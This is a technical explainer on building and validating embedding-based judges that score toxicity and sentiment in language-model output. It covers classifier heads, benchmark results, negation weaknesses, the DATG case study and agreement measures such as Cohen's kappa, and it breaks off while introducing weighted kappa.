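# Text embedding models as automatic judges of toxicity, sentiment and other attributes in generated text

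## What an embedding judge is and what it is used for

A text embedding model is a neural network that turns a passage of text into a vector, a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on the length of the passage. A small trained classifier, called the classifier head, can use this vector to score the text for an attribute, such as how toxic or how positive it is. The embedding model and classifier head together form an embedding judge. Language model researchers want such scores for text written by a generator, which is a language model together with its prompt and its method of picking each next word.

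### From a sentence to a verdict

In *Attribute Alignment*, Yu, Yu and Sagae (2021) deliberately gave GPT-2 a negative opening, "The food is awful", and steered it towards positive sentiment. The result was "The food is awful but the service is amazing!" Many readers would probably call this mixed rather than positive, but an embedding judge still has to turn it into a number.

First, a tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The embedding model then computes a vector for every token. The surrounding tokens affect that vector, so "amazing" gets different numbers here than it would in "amazing how bad the food is". Pooling then combines the token vectors into a single vector, the embedding, either by averaging them or by keeping only the vector at one position, often a special marker at the start.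 *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as the typical architecture of the field. The models compared in *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) produce embeddings of between 1.2 and 16.4 kilobytes per text, or roughly 300 to 4,100 numbers at four bytes each.

One of those numbers alone usually means nothing. The useful information is in how the vectors lie relative to each other, which depends on training. Developers typically show the network pairs of related texts alongside unrelated ones, and adjust its weights so that related texts get similar vectors and unrelated texts get dissimilar ones. This method, called contrastive learning, rewards similarity of meaning in general and doesn't guarantee a clear direction for sentiment or toxicity. But some developers also mix in labelled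 data, treating two texts with the same label as a related pair, and Zhang and colleagues list film reviews and toxic comments among the common training sets.

The classifier head does the rest. In its simplest form it is a logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here x is the embedding, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The developer fits w and b to labeled texts. The dot product w · x multiplies each number in the embedding by its weight and adds up the results, and the outer function converts w · x + b to a score between 0 and 1. For example, if w · x + b were 0.8 for the restaurant sentence (an invented figure), the score would be 0.69.

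To turn a score into a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold above which a text counts as having the attribute. The sentence is positive at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

### Why researchers score text automatically

Most of the demand for embedding judges comes from controlled text generation, which tries to make a language model write with a chosen attribute. Experiments in this field compare several steering methods on several models over a large set of prompts. *Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* (2024), a fairly typical example, introduces a method called DATG for lowering toxicity and flipping the sentiment of film reviews. Its experiment uses four sets of 1,000 prompts, five language models and six ways of generating text, which makes 120,000 texts with one output per prompt. Rating them at ten seconds each would take one person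 about 333 hours, or eight working weeks, and a careful study would use more than one rater per text.

Before DATG writes its answer to a prompt, it generates 30 trial sentences, scores each one, and uses the scores to decide which words to encourage and which to suppress. Across all the prompts and models, that makes 600,000 sentences to score in addition to the finished outputs. DATG needs these scores while it is running, so human raters could not provide them. A classifier whose scores shape the text is a guiding classifier, and one that only measures the finished output is a reporting classifier. DATG's guiding classifier is a head on an embedding model, bge-large-en-v1.5, while the published toxicity and sentiment figures come from two other classifiers.

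Human rating is still used, but its role has changed. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) treats it as the most precise method and the ideal one when there is money for it, with automatic scoring as a fast, cheap substitute. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes automatic evaluation as enough for most purposes and human evaluation as a valuable supplement. Even when people rate texts, a classifier may determine which ones they see. Yu and colleagues generated 30 texts for each prompt and target attribute and scored them all with a classifier, but their human raters saw only texts selected as the most relevant to the attribute.

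### Toxicity and sentiment

Toxicity is the harder of the two to define. The best-known definition comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that launched a comment-scoring service, Perspective API, in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The definition used "you" instead of "someone" at launch, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). With the newer wording, raters have to guess how other people would react instead of relying on their own reaction.

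Read literally, the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Friends who swear at each other cheerfully may be rude without driving anybody away, so their comments wouldn't qualify. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that under the service's labelling instructions, either rudeness or the expected departure is enough for a toxic label. That may not be true of every version of the instructions. The version on the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, offers raters four grades (very toxic, toxic, hard to say, not toxic) and still describes a toxic comment as both rude and likely to make people leave. In practice, the looser standard may come from the raters rather than the instructions.

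Under Jigsaw's definition, whether a text is toxic depends partly on the reader. People differ in what would make them leave a discussion, and *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues) links those differences to group membership and past experience of harassment. The definition also fits generated text awkwardly, because a model that continues a prompt isn't taking part in a discussion that someone could leave. One workable reading is to call a generated text toxic if it would meet the definition when posted as a comment.

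Sentiment is whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable view of its subject. Labels for it are usually simpler, mainly because the writer has often supplied one already. A film review comes with a star rating, which a researcher can convert into "positive" or "negative" without asking anyone to read the review. In the task list of *MMTEB* (2025), a large benchmark for embedding models, the labels for IMDB film reviews are "derived", while those for toxic conversations are "human-annotated". Sentiment labels can't always be derived this way, and the same list includes a set of tweets whose sentiment people labelled by hand. A single positive-or-negative label also handles mixed opinions badly, as the restaurant sentence shows.

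### Three kinds of judge

The simplest embedding judge leaves the embedding model unchanged and trains only the head, which takes the frozen embedding as input. Benchmarks routinely test embedding models this way. Muennighoff and colleagues embed a training set and a test set, fit a logistic regression to the training embeddings in at most 100 iterations, and measure its accuracy on the test set. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) still uses the same method. One advantage is that a researcher can embed a text once and feed the same vector to a toxicity head, a sentiment head and a formality head, each of which adds almost no computation.

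A fine-tuned encoder classifier has a similar structure, with an encoder that reads the text and a small output layer on top, but the developer trains both together on the labelled data, so the encoder's weights also adapt to the task. The standard example is Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier from the company Unitary. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* describes its three versions, which are built on the pretrained encoders BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. Each version was fine-tuned on one of Jigsaw's public comment datasets. Classifiers like this are widely used to evaluate language models. *Head Pursuit* (2025) uses one based on RoBERTa, alongside a count of toxic words, to check whether an intervention inside the language model Mistral made its responses less toxic.

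Amazon's evaluation tool for language models runs a version of Detoxify by default. Its documentation, Amazon Web Services' *Toxicity*, includes an example in which a model continues a news story about a man with a pistol. The man demands money, takes it from the victim and runs. The classifier returns 0.0013 for toxicity and 0.00006 for threat. These low scores make sense because the passage describes an armed robbery but doesn't threaten anyone.

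Perspective API is also a fine-tuned encoder classifier, but it runs on Google's servers. Users send in text and get back scores for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, profanity and threat. The service closes at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. The encoder, a Charformer, reads raw bytes instead of looking up tokens in a vocabulary, which helps with misspellings and emojis. A pooling step then reduces its output to one vector, and a linear layer turns that vector into scores. This model went live in December 2021 for ten new languages only, and English stayed on an older model at the time. Jigsaw's *Research* now lists the Charformer as the model in use, but doesn't give a date for each language. "Perspective" in two papers from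 different years may well refer to two different classifiers.

An LLM judge needs no classifier training. The researcher writes instructions to a large language model and reads its answer. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which asks for sentiment, topic and formality labels together. Much of the prompt deals with damaged text, because steering a generator hard can make it repeat itself or produce broken grammar. It tells the model to label such text anyway, and to answer "none" only when there is no content left to interpret. To change what an LLM judge looks for, the researcher adds a sentence to the prompt, whereas a classifier head would need newly labelled examples.

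Embedding judges and fine-tuned encoder classifiers overlap. If a developer adds a head to an embedding model and trains both together, the result fits both descriptions. DATG's guiding classifier may be an example. *Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* describes an embedding model with an external head and then gives settings for fine-tuning "the classifiers", which could mean the head alone or the whole network. The small learning rate, 0.00001, suggests that the whole network was trained but does not confirm it.

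The overlap affects how to interpret the evidence, because much of the published work on toxicity scoring concerns Perspective. A fault that comes from the labels should carry over to any head trained on the same comments, but a fault that comes from how one encoder changed during fine-tuning may not.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

To measure how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people. The invented counts below are for 1,000 generated texts.

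| | Raters: toxic | Raters: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: toxic | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Judge: not toxic | 20 | 840 | 860 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 80 texts that both the judge and the raters mark as toxic are true positives. The 60 that only the judge marks are false positives, the 20 that only the raters mark are false negatives, and the 840 that neither marks are true negatives. "True" here means that the judge's label matches the raters'. Raters also disagree among themselves, so studies often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

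Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of toxic texts that the judge flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of harmless texts that it passes, 840 out of 900, or 0.93. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, 80 out of 140, or 0.57. So although this judge flags most of the toxic texts, more than four in ten of its flags are wrong. Precision also depends on how common toxicity is. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts were toxic, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 8 toxic texts and 66 harmless ones, and precision would drop to 0.11.

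F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 for the judge in the table. It leaves out true negatives. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, includes them, which can make a judge look better than it is. The judge in the table has an accuracy of 0.92, but a judge that never flagged anything would still get 0.90.

All these figures describe a judge at one threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but usually increases misses. Rank correlation doesn't require a threshold because it compares orderings. Suppose people rank five texts from least to most toxic, and the judge's scores produce the same order except that the first two texts are swapped and so are the last two. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of texts and D is the sum of the squared differences in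 rank. Four texts are off by one place each, so D is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other.

That formula assumes no ties. When there are ties, researchers give tied texts their average rank and compute an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For the yes-or-no verdicts in the table, where nearly everything ties, this gives 0.63. Rank correlation is more informative on the raw scores, but it measures only their order. A judge that gave five texts scores from 0.01 to 0.05 in exactly the right order would get a correlation of 1, but would flag none of them at a threshold of 0.5.

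## Building the judge: labels, embedding model and classifier head

To build an embedding judge, a developer starts with texts that people have labelled for the attribute and sets some aside for testing. The embedding model turns the remaining texts into vectors. The developer trains the classifier head on most of these vectors and uses the rest to choose the threshold, then counts the judge's errors on the test texts. The head is simple and trains quickly. The harder decisions are which embedding model to use and how closely the labelled texts need to resemble the ones the judge will score.

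### From token vectors to one embedding

Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, give the exact steps for a small open model from Google. For text alone it uses 271 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Its 24 layers produce a vector of 512 numbers for every token. Mean pooling averages these vectors, a linear layer f stretches the average to 768 numbers, and a final step divides the result by its own length:

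m = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_L) / L

e = f(m) / ‖f(m)‖

Here t₁ to t_L are the token vectors, L is the number of tokens, and e is the embedding. The final division gives every embedding a length of 1, so embeddings differ only in direction.

Mean pooling weights every token equally, so a one-token insult makes up 10% of a ten-token reply but only 0.5% of a 200-token reply. The actual dilution is smaller because the model's layers mix information between tokens before pooling, so the insult also changes the vectors of the words around it. Schechter Vera and colleagues suspected dilution in video tasks, where accuracy fell from 48.5 to 46.5 when they raised the maximum number of tokens per frame from 280 to 560.

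### The mathematics of the head

In shorter notation, the head computes p = σ(w·e + b), where p is the score and σ, the logistic function, turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Let y be the label, 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one. Training looks for the w and b that make the cross-entropy loss small:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For a toxic text, the loss reduces to −ln p, which is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. A confident mistake therefore produces a far larger loss than a hesitant one.

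To reduce the loss, the developer needs its gradient, the rate at which it changes with each weight. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the derivative of p with respect to z, the sum w·e + b, is p(1 − p). Their product, p − y, is the derivative of the loss with respect to z. The derivative of z with respect to each weight is the matching number in e, and with respect to b it is 1, so the gradient is (p − y)e for the weights and p − y for b.

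An embedding of only three numbers might be e = (0.6, −0.2, 0.1), with w = (4, −1, 2) and b = −1.5. The dot product is 2.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.8, so z is 1.3 and p is about 0.79. If raters called the text toxic, p − y is −0.21 and the gradient for the weights is roughly (−0.13, 0.04, −0.02). Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1, the weights become (4.13, −1.04, 2.02) and b becomes −1.29. The same text now has a z of 1.60 and a score of about 0.83.

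If raters had called this text harmless, the error would have been 0.79 rather than −0.21, and one step would have cut the score to 0.55. Real training averages the gradient over a batch of texts and repeats the step many times, usually at a much smaller learning rate.

Even a head this simple can overfit, meaning it fits its training texts but does poorly on new ones. With 768 weights and a constant, it can usually reproduce any labelling of up to 769 texts, even a random one. Perfect accuracy on 500 training texts is therefore no evidence that the head works. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for large weights to the loss. Shorter embeddings also help, and they may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Schechter Vera and colleagues kept only the first 128 of the 768 numbers, average accuracy on English classification fell from 88.8% to 87.6%.

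### How much of the network to train

With a frozen embedding, training changes only w and b. Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder's weights through backpropagation. The gradient with respect to the embedding is (p − y)w, or about (−0.86, 0.21, −0.43) in the example, and the encoder's weights change so that the embeddings of toxic texts move in the direction of w. The encoder can then separate texts that it used to place close together. But training now adjusts hundreds of millions of numbers instead of 769, so the model can overfit a small dataset much more easily.

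Full fine-tuning also takes more compute. A frozen model embeds each training text once, while fine-tuning runs the whole encoder on every text in each epoch, or pass through the training texts. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so 20 epochs take roughly 60 times as much as embedding the texts once.

SetFit, a method from 2022, is meant for developers with very few labels. It first trains the encoder by contrastive learning, treating two texts as related if they share a label, and then trains a logistic head on the adjusted embeddings. Eight toxic and eight harmless texts make 120 pairs, 56 with matching labels and 64 without, so the encoder gets many more training examples than there are labels. But the pairs still contain only 16 texts. If all eight toxic texts are about politics, the encoder may group texts by topic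 instead of toxicity.

| | Frozen embedding | SetFit | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training changes | Head only | Encoder on pairs, then head | Encoder and head together |
| Labels, as a rough guide | Hundreds or more | About 8 to 64 per class | Thousands or more |
| Computing cost | One pass per text | Short training run on a GPU | Many passes per text, forward and backward |
| Main risk of overfitting | More weights than texts | Accidents of a tiny sample | Encoder adapts to the quirks of one dataset |

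Schechter Vera and colleagues found that their own embedding model overfit during fine-tuning. They reduced the overfitting by averaging the final weights with those from a much earlier point in the same run. A developer who fine-tunes a judge could try this too.

A frozen embedding is a sensible starting point for a new judge. It takes little work, and if its accuracy on held-out texts is good enough, fine-tuning is unnecessary.

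### What benchmark scores say about embedding models

MTEB, the benchmark by Muennighoff and colleagues, is the obvious place to choose an embedding model. It tests classification by training a logistic regression on frozen embeddings. The current English version has eight classification tasks, listed in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026). Only three concern toxicity or sentiment, and they use online comments, IMDB film reviews and tweets. Most of the others involve identifying what a request is about, such as which of 77 banking questions a customer has.

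A model's average over these tasks can therefore hide its performance on the attribute being judged. EmbeddingGemma 2 averages 88.8%, which includes 91.0% on toxic comments, 91.0% on film reviews, 66.4% on tweets and 98.7% on identifying the domain of a request. Among the models with fewer than a billion parameters that Schechter Vera and colleagues list, jina-embed-v5-text-nano has the highest average, at 90.1%. The older mxbai-embed-large-v1 averages 79.1%.

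El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) published separate scores for 26 embedding models and ten large language models in *The Embedder's Dilemma*. They used 500 test texts for each of the three toxicity and sentiment tasks. For the embedding models, they replaced the logistic head with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training texts with the most similar embeddings and copies their labels, so their figures are not official MTEB scores. The table gives accuracy in percent for a selection of the models.

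| Model | Year | Toxic comments | Film reviews | Tweets (three labels) | Domain of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jina-v5-S | 2026 | 94.4 | 95.9 | 68.5 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-E-8B | 2025 | 92.0 | 97.8 | 77.8 | 98.1 |
| KaLM-12B | 2025 | 90.2 | 96.3 | 76.1 | 98.5 |
| EmbGemma-300M | 2025 | 83.4 | 91.9 | 59.8 | 98.6 |
| F2LLM-14B | 2026 | 58.7 | 91.2 | 56.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompted) | 2026 | 89.6 | 98.0 | 64.2 | 95.5 |

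Every embedding model in the table identifies the domain of a request almost perfectly, but their scores on toxic comments range from 58.7% to 94.4%, where chance is 50%. Size doesn't explain the differences between models such as F2LLM-14B, with 14 billion parameters, and Jina-v5-S, with 596 million. Small gaps between the top scores mean little, because with 500 texts a score of 92% has a margin of error of about ±2.4 points.

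El Assadi and colleagues point out that developers train leading embedding models on data that overlaps with these tasks, and this overlap probably explains some of the high scores. If a model's training data included toxic comments grouped by label, its embeddings will separate toxic from harmless comments of that kind unusually well, but they may do worse on insults in a short story or a customer service chat.

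The comparison with Gemini is also uneven, because the embedding models had the full labelled training set while Gemini had only instructions. But giving a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, five labelled examples per task helped little or not at all on the tasks with few labels. The difference in cost is clearer, since one pass over all 37 tasks in the study cost $154 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and three cents with Jina-v5-S.

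### Why topic is often clearer than tone or negation

The F2LLM row shows what can happen when training rewards similarity of meaning. A typical training pair is a question and its answer, or two sentences that report the same event. The two texts share a topic, so an encoder that represents topic well will match most pairs correctly. This training does much less to teach the encoder to separate a polite complaint about a late train from an abusive one.

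Negation causes a related problem, which *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the words around a word reveal its meaning. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, as do a sentence and its negation, so an encoder that relies on context tends to give them similar vectors.

One test in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) measured this effect by comparing "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. For bge-large-en-v1.5, the embedding model used in DATG's guiding classifier, the negation had a higher similarity to the original (0.94) than the paraphrase did (0.89).

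Cao then repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When people rated two sentences as very different, the embedding models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the other sentence 99% of the time, which is reasonable because a sentence and its negation share a topic. For pairs that people considered roughly equivalent, the negation was still closer in 52% of cases. The models usually placed the other sentence closer only when it was a near-paraphrase, and then in 77% of cases.

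These results concern similarity, which a classifier head doesn't use. Similarity adds up the contributions of all the dimensions, so a large difference in topic can outweigh a small difference in tone. A head can give the tone dimensions a lot of weight and the topic dimensions almost none. Cao's remedy similarly measures how much each dimension helps to tell paraphrases from negations, and gives the helpful ones more weight without retraining the embedding model. Nearest-neighbour classification has no such weights, so F2LLM-14B might do considerably better on toxicity with a trained head than its 58.7% suggests.

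Some evidence suggests that embeddings contain information about negation that a classifier head could use. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined text encoders from models that match captions to images. Adding "not" to a concept shifted its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, and the shifts for different concepts pointed in broadly the same direction (average cosine similarity 0.62).

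For sentiment, however, a consistent shift is not enough. Suppose "not" always added the same vector d to an embedding. The head's sum z would change by w·d every time. But w·d would have to be below zero to flip "good" to negative and above zero to flip "bad" to positive, and no choice of w does both. A linear head can handle both "not good" and "not bad" only if the encoder makes the shift from "not" depend on the word it negates.

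Encoders don't always represent negation well. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested models that match text to audio. In one of them, WAVE-7B, negating a sound changed the text embedding only 12% as much as replacing the sound with another. The embeddings also captured which sounds a sentence mentioned better than which ones it negated. A sentiment judge with this weakness would struggle to separate "The plot isn't dull and the acting is good" from "The plot is dull and the acting isn't good". Encoders trained on captions may handle negation worse than general text embedding models do, so the problem may be smaller in a judge built on a general model.

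A judge can label film reviews accurately while missing every "not" in them, because a long review gives many other clues to its author's opinion. The meaning of a short generated sentence may depend on a single "not". A developer can test the judge by writing about 50 pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation, or only in politeness, and counting how often the score moves in the right direction. If it often doesn't, the encoder probably needs fine-tuning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* does this with contrastive examples written by a large language model.

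### A worked case: the classifier inside DATG

The 2024 study *Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* shows how such a classifier performs. Its models are now old, but it documents the classifier unusually well. The researchers trained a separate version for each attribute. The toxicity version was trained on comments from Jigsaw's 2017 Toxic Comment Classification Challenge and reached 93.39% accuracy, using a set of 42,768 comments, half of them toxic. The sentiment version used 50,000 IMDB reviews, half of them positive, and reached 95.90%. Both versions trained on 90% of their texts for 20 epochs, in batches of 32.

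When the aim is to make a generator less toxic, the classifier scores each of the 30 trial sentences on how well it fits the non-toxic target. DATG builds two graphs from these sentences, in which every token is a node and a link joins each token to the one that follows it. Each sentence adds its score to its links in the positive graph and 1 minus its score to its links in the negative graph. If two words appear next to each other in the same order in two sentences that score 0.1 and 0.2, their link gets 0.3 in the positive graph and 1.7 in the negative one.

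A ranking algorithm picks the ten most important tokens in each graph, which then guide the generator's final answer. At every step, the variant DATG-L adds 4 to the generator's raw score for each of the ten good tokens and subtracts 6 for each of the ten bad ones. Relative to an ordinary word, this makes a good token about 55 times as likely and a bad token about 400 times less likely. Instead of changing the scores, the variant DATG-P lists the words in an instruction before the prompt.

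FUDGE, an older method in the comparison, uses a classifier at every step to adjust the probabilities of the top 100 next tokens according to how likely each is to lead to the desired attribute. PREADD compares the generator's predictions with and without an instruction to be toxic, then steers the output away from the predictions made with that instruction. The last method is simply to tell the generator not to be toxic.

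The table gives averages over five language models on the 1,000 most toxic prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, here GPT-2 large, predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.3508 | 33.21 |
| Plain instruction | 0.3618 | 34.11 |
| PREADD | 0.2868 | 58.13 |
| FUDGE | 0.2862 | 368.45 |
| DATG-L | 0.2310 | 33.92 |
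| DATG-P | 0.3892 | 44.78 |

DATG-L cut toxicity by about a third and barely affected fluency. FUDGE also reduced toxicity, but much of its output was nonsense, such as "MCTDRbanner four can direct just continue". FUDGE would look about as good as PREADD on toxicity score alone, so studies of this kind also report fluency.

Toxicity was scored with Perspective API, and sentiment with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-5, a different set of film reviews from the one used for the guiding classifier. Perspective isn't fully independent of the guiding toxicity classifier, because Jigsaw developed Perspective and also supplied the comments used to train the guiding classifier. If both miss the same kinds of toxic text, the table won't show it.

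The gains on sentiment depended on the direction. DATG-L turned 45.9% of negative openings into positive texts, compared with 36.6% for no control. It turned 31.9% of positive openings into negative texts, compared with 42.8% for FUDGE and 42.5% for DATG-P.

### Matching the judge to the text it will score

The classifier's 95.90% accuracy was measured on IMDB reviews, but DATG applied it to continuations of at most 32 tokens. An IMDB review averages about 264 tokens, eight times as many, based on the token counts that El Assadi and colleagues publish. The continuations can also change the subject. One of DATG's negative openings, from a film review, is "this thing works on no level whatsoever for me". A generator continued it with a complaint about Adobe Flash Player, so a film review classifier would have had to judge text about a software problem.

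*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) warns that ordinary classifiers can fail on text from a new domain, and that a constraint on a whole text is hard to check when only its beginning exists. FUDGE addresses the second problem by training its classifier on the beginnings of texts as well as on complete ones. Any judge that will score fragments should likewise be trained on them.

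A classifier head learns whatever correlates with the label in its training texts, whether that is the attribute, a writing style or the mention of an identity group. Yu and colleagues trained a steering method on film reviews and found that it captured the style of the reviews along with their sentiment, so they added a separate component to capture the style. For a judge, a simpler solution is to collect labelled texts from several sources, so that no single style correlates with the label.

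Embedding models can perform worse when a text is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) had a language model paraphrase, shorten, expand or translate benchmark texts, or change how formal they were. Human raters mostly agreed that the rewritten texts kept their meaning. On English data, the average score of 11 embedding models still fell by 8.4 points, or by 4.6 without the translations. Larger models scored higher, but the drop stayed at around five points in most cases. These averages cover eight kinds of task, so the loss for a toxicity or sentiment head could be larger or smaller.

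The surest way to make the training text resemble the text the judge will score is to label some of the generator's output. A few hundred of these labeled texts can be added to a larger public dataset for training. Another few hundred should be kept for testing, because the judge's accuracy on the generator's output can only be measured on labeled output it wasn't trained on.

Toxic comments are usually a minority. If 5% of the training texts are toxic, the harmless ones dominate the loss, and a head can reach a fairly low loss by giving nearly every text a low toxicity score. DATG avoids this by using equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. Weighting the loss on toxic texts more heavily has a similar effect without discarding data.

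However, a head trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts scores new texts as if half of them were toxic. To correct this, the developer can convert the score to odds, p / (1 − p), and multiply them by the odds of toxicity in the texts to be judged. For example, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If 10% of the generated texts are toxic, the odds of toxicity are 1 to 9, and the product is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The correction assumes that the toxic texts in the training data are of the same kind as those being judged, and likewise the harmless ones.

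Precision also drops when toxic texts are rarer than in a balanced set. If DATG's toxicity classifier were right on 93.39% of toxic texts and the same share of harmless texts, its precision would be 93% on a balanced set but 61% where 10% of texts are toxic.

A judge can score the generator's continuation alone or together with the prompt. In one of DATG's most toxic prompts, a man swears at a group of people, and DATG-L continued it with "right back at you". This continuation is harmless on its own but returns the insult when read after the prompt. However, a judge that scores both parts will also penalize the generator for the prompt's swearing. With mean pooling, a 20-token prompt followed by a 32-token continuation supplies 38% of the token vectors averaged into the embedding.

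Jigsaw's comments are separate posts, so a head trained on them is better suited to scoring the continuation alone than the prompt and continuation together. If context matters, raters should see the prompt when they label each continuation, and the developer should train the head on the two together. Some embedding models are also designed for text that begins with a short phrase naming the task. EmbeddingGemma 2 has one for classification, and the developer should use it in both training and scoring.

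Every embedding model has a maximum input length, which is 512 tokens for bge-large-en-v1.5. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma 2 on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. Common software cuts off text beyond the limit without an error message, so a judge could miss abuse in the final paragraph of a long story.

The developer can instead split a long text into pieces and score each one. For toxicity, it makes sense to keep the highest score, since one abusive paragraph is enough to make a text toxic. However, keeping the highest score makes false flags more likely. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag 18% of harmless texts that have ten pieces. The developer therefore has to set the threshold using texts of about the same length, split in the same way. For sentiment, averaging the scores is usually better, because a single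 unhappy paragraph doesn't make a favourable review negative.

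## Checking the judge against human raters

Developers usually test a classifier head on texts held out from its training dataset. This catches overfitting, but it can't show that the judge works on generated text. A random split puts texts from the same websites, labeled by the same raters, in both parts. A head that has only learned to detect swearing can therefore do well on the held-out comments but miss a generator's politely worded insults. The test also counts a verdict as correct when the head repeats the raters' mistakes, such as marking sarcastic abuse as harmless.

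A proper validation compares the judge with human raters on text from the generators being evaluated. The researcher has several people label a sample of that text, measures how well they agree with each other, and then measures how well the judge agrees with them.

### Collecting the labels

The sample should include outputs from every generator in the study, because the judge may make more mistakes on one than on another. It should also cover the whole range of scores. If 3% of outputs are toxic, a random sample of 200 will contain about six toxic texts, so researchers often label extra high-scoring texts and then have to correct for the uneven sampling. In this invented example, a judge has scored 10,000 outputs and people have labelled 100 from each score range.

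| Score | Outputs | Labelled | Toxic among labelled | Estimated toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 9,000 | 100 | 2 | 180 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 600 | 100 | 40 | 240 |
| Above 0.8 | 400 | 100 | 85 | 340 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the judge flags 85 of the 127 toxic texts in the sample, an apparent sensitivity of 0.67. Among all 10,000 outputs, it flags about 340 of 760 toxic texts, a sensitivity of 0.45. Most of the drop comes from the two toxic texts in the lowest score range, since each represents 90 outputs. Two toxic texts out of 100 also give only a very rough estimate of the toxic share in that range. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%, which would put the sensitivity between 0.54 and 0.28. Low-scoring texts therefore need more labels than the others, even though they are dull to label because nearly all of them are harmless.

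Before labelling starts, the raters need a written definition with examples of borderline cases. For toxicity, it should specify whether swearing at nobody in particular counts, whether an insult spoken by a character in a story counts, and whether raters should consider the prompt. For sentiment, it should specify how to label mixed opinions.

The raters should not see the judge's score, the name of the generator or each other's labels. Three raters per text are enough to give a majority on any yes-or-no question. A pilot round helps to find problems in the definition while they are still easy to fix. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had annotators complete a pilot of 350 tasks and allowed only those who reached 80% accuracy to move on to the main labelling.

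### Agreement beyond chance

Accuracy flatters a judge when toxic texts are rare. Suppose the judge's verdicts on 200 texts compare with the human ones as follows.

| | Humans: toxic | Humans: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: toxic | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Judge: not toxic | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

They agree on 180 texts, or 90%. But both call 85% of the texts harmless, so they would agree on most of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

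κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.90. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the human raters kept their overall rates but labelled texts independently of each other. They would both label 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of texts "toxic" and 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% "not toxic", so Pₑ is 0.745. Kappa is then 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61, which means the judge achieved about 61% of the possible improvement over chance agreement.

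On a common scale from 1977, which Han and colleagues also use, kappas of 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. The example's kappa is on the border between moderate and substantial. These labels are only conventions. Kappa also depends on how common the attribute is. The judge in the table has a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.94. If both stayed the same on a sample with only 2% toxic texts, raw agreement would rise to 94% but kappa would fall to 0.27. Two kappas are therefore hard to compare unless the samples contain similar shares of toxic text, and a kappa from a sample that over-represents high-scoring texts doesn't describe agreement on the generator's ordinary output.

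Weighted kappa is for labels with an order, such as harmless, borderline and toxic. It counts a disagreement between neighbouring labels as less serious than one between opposite ends:

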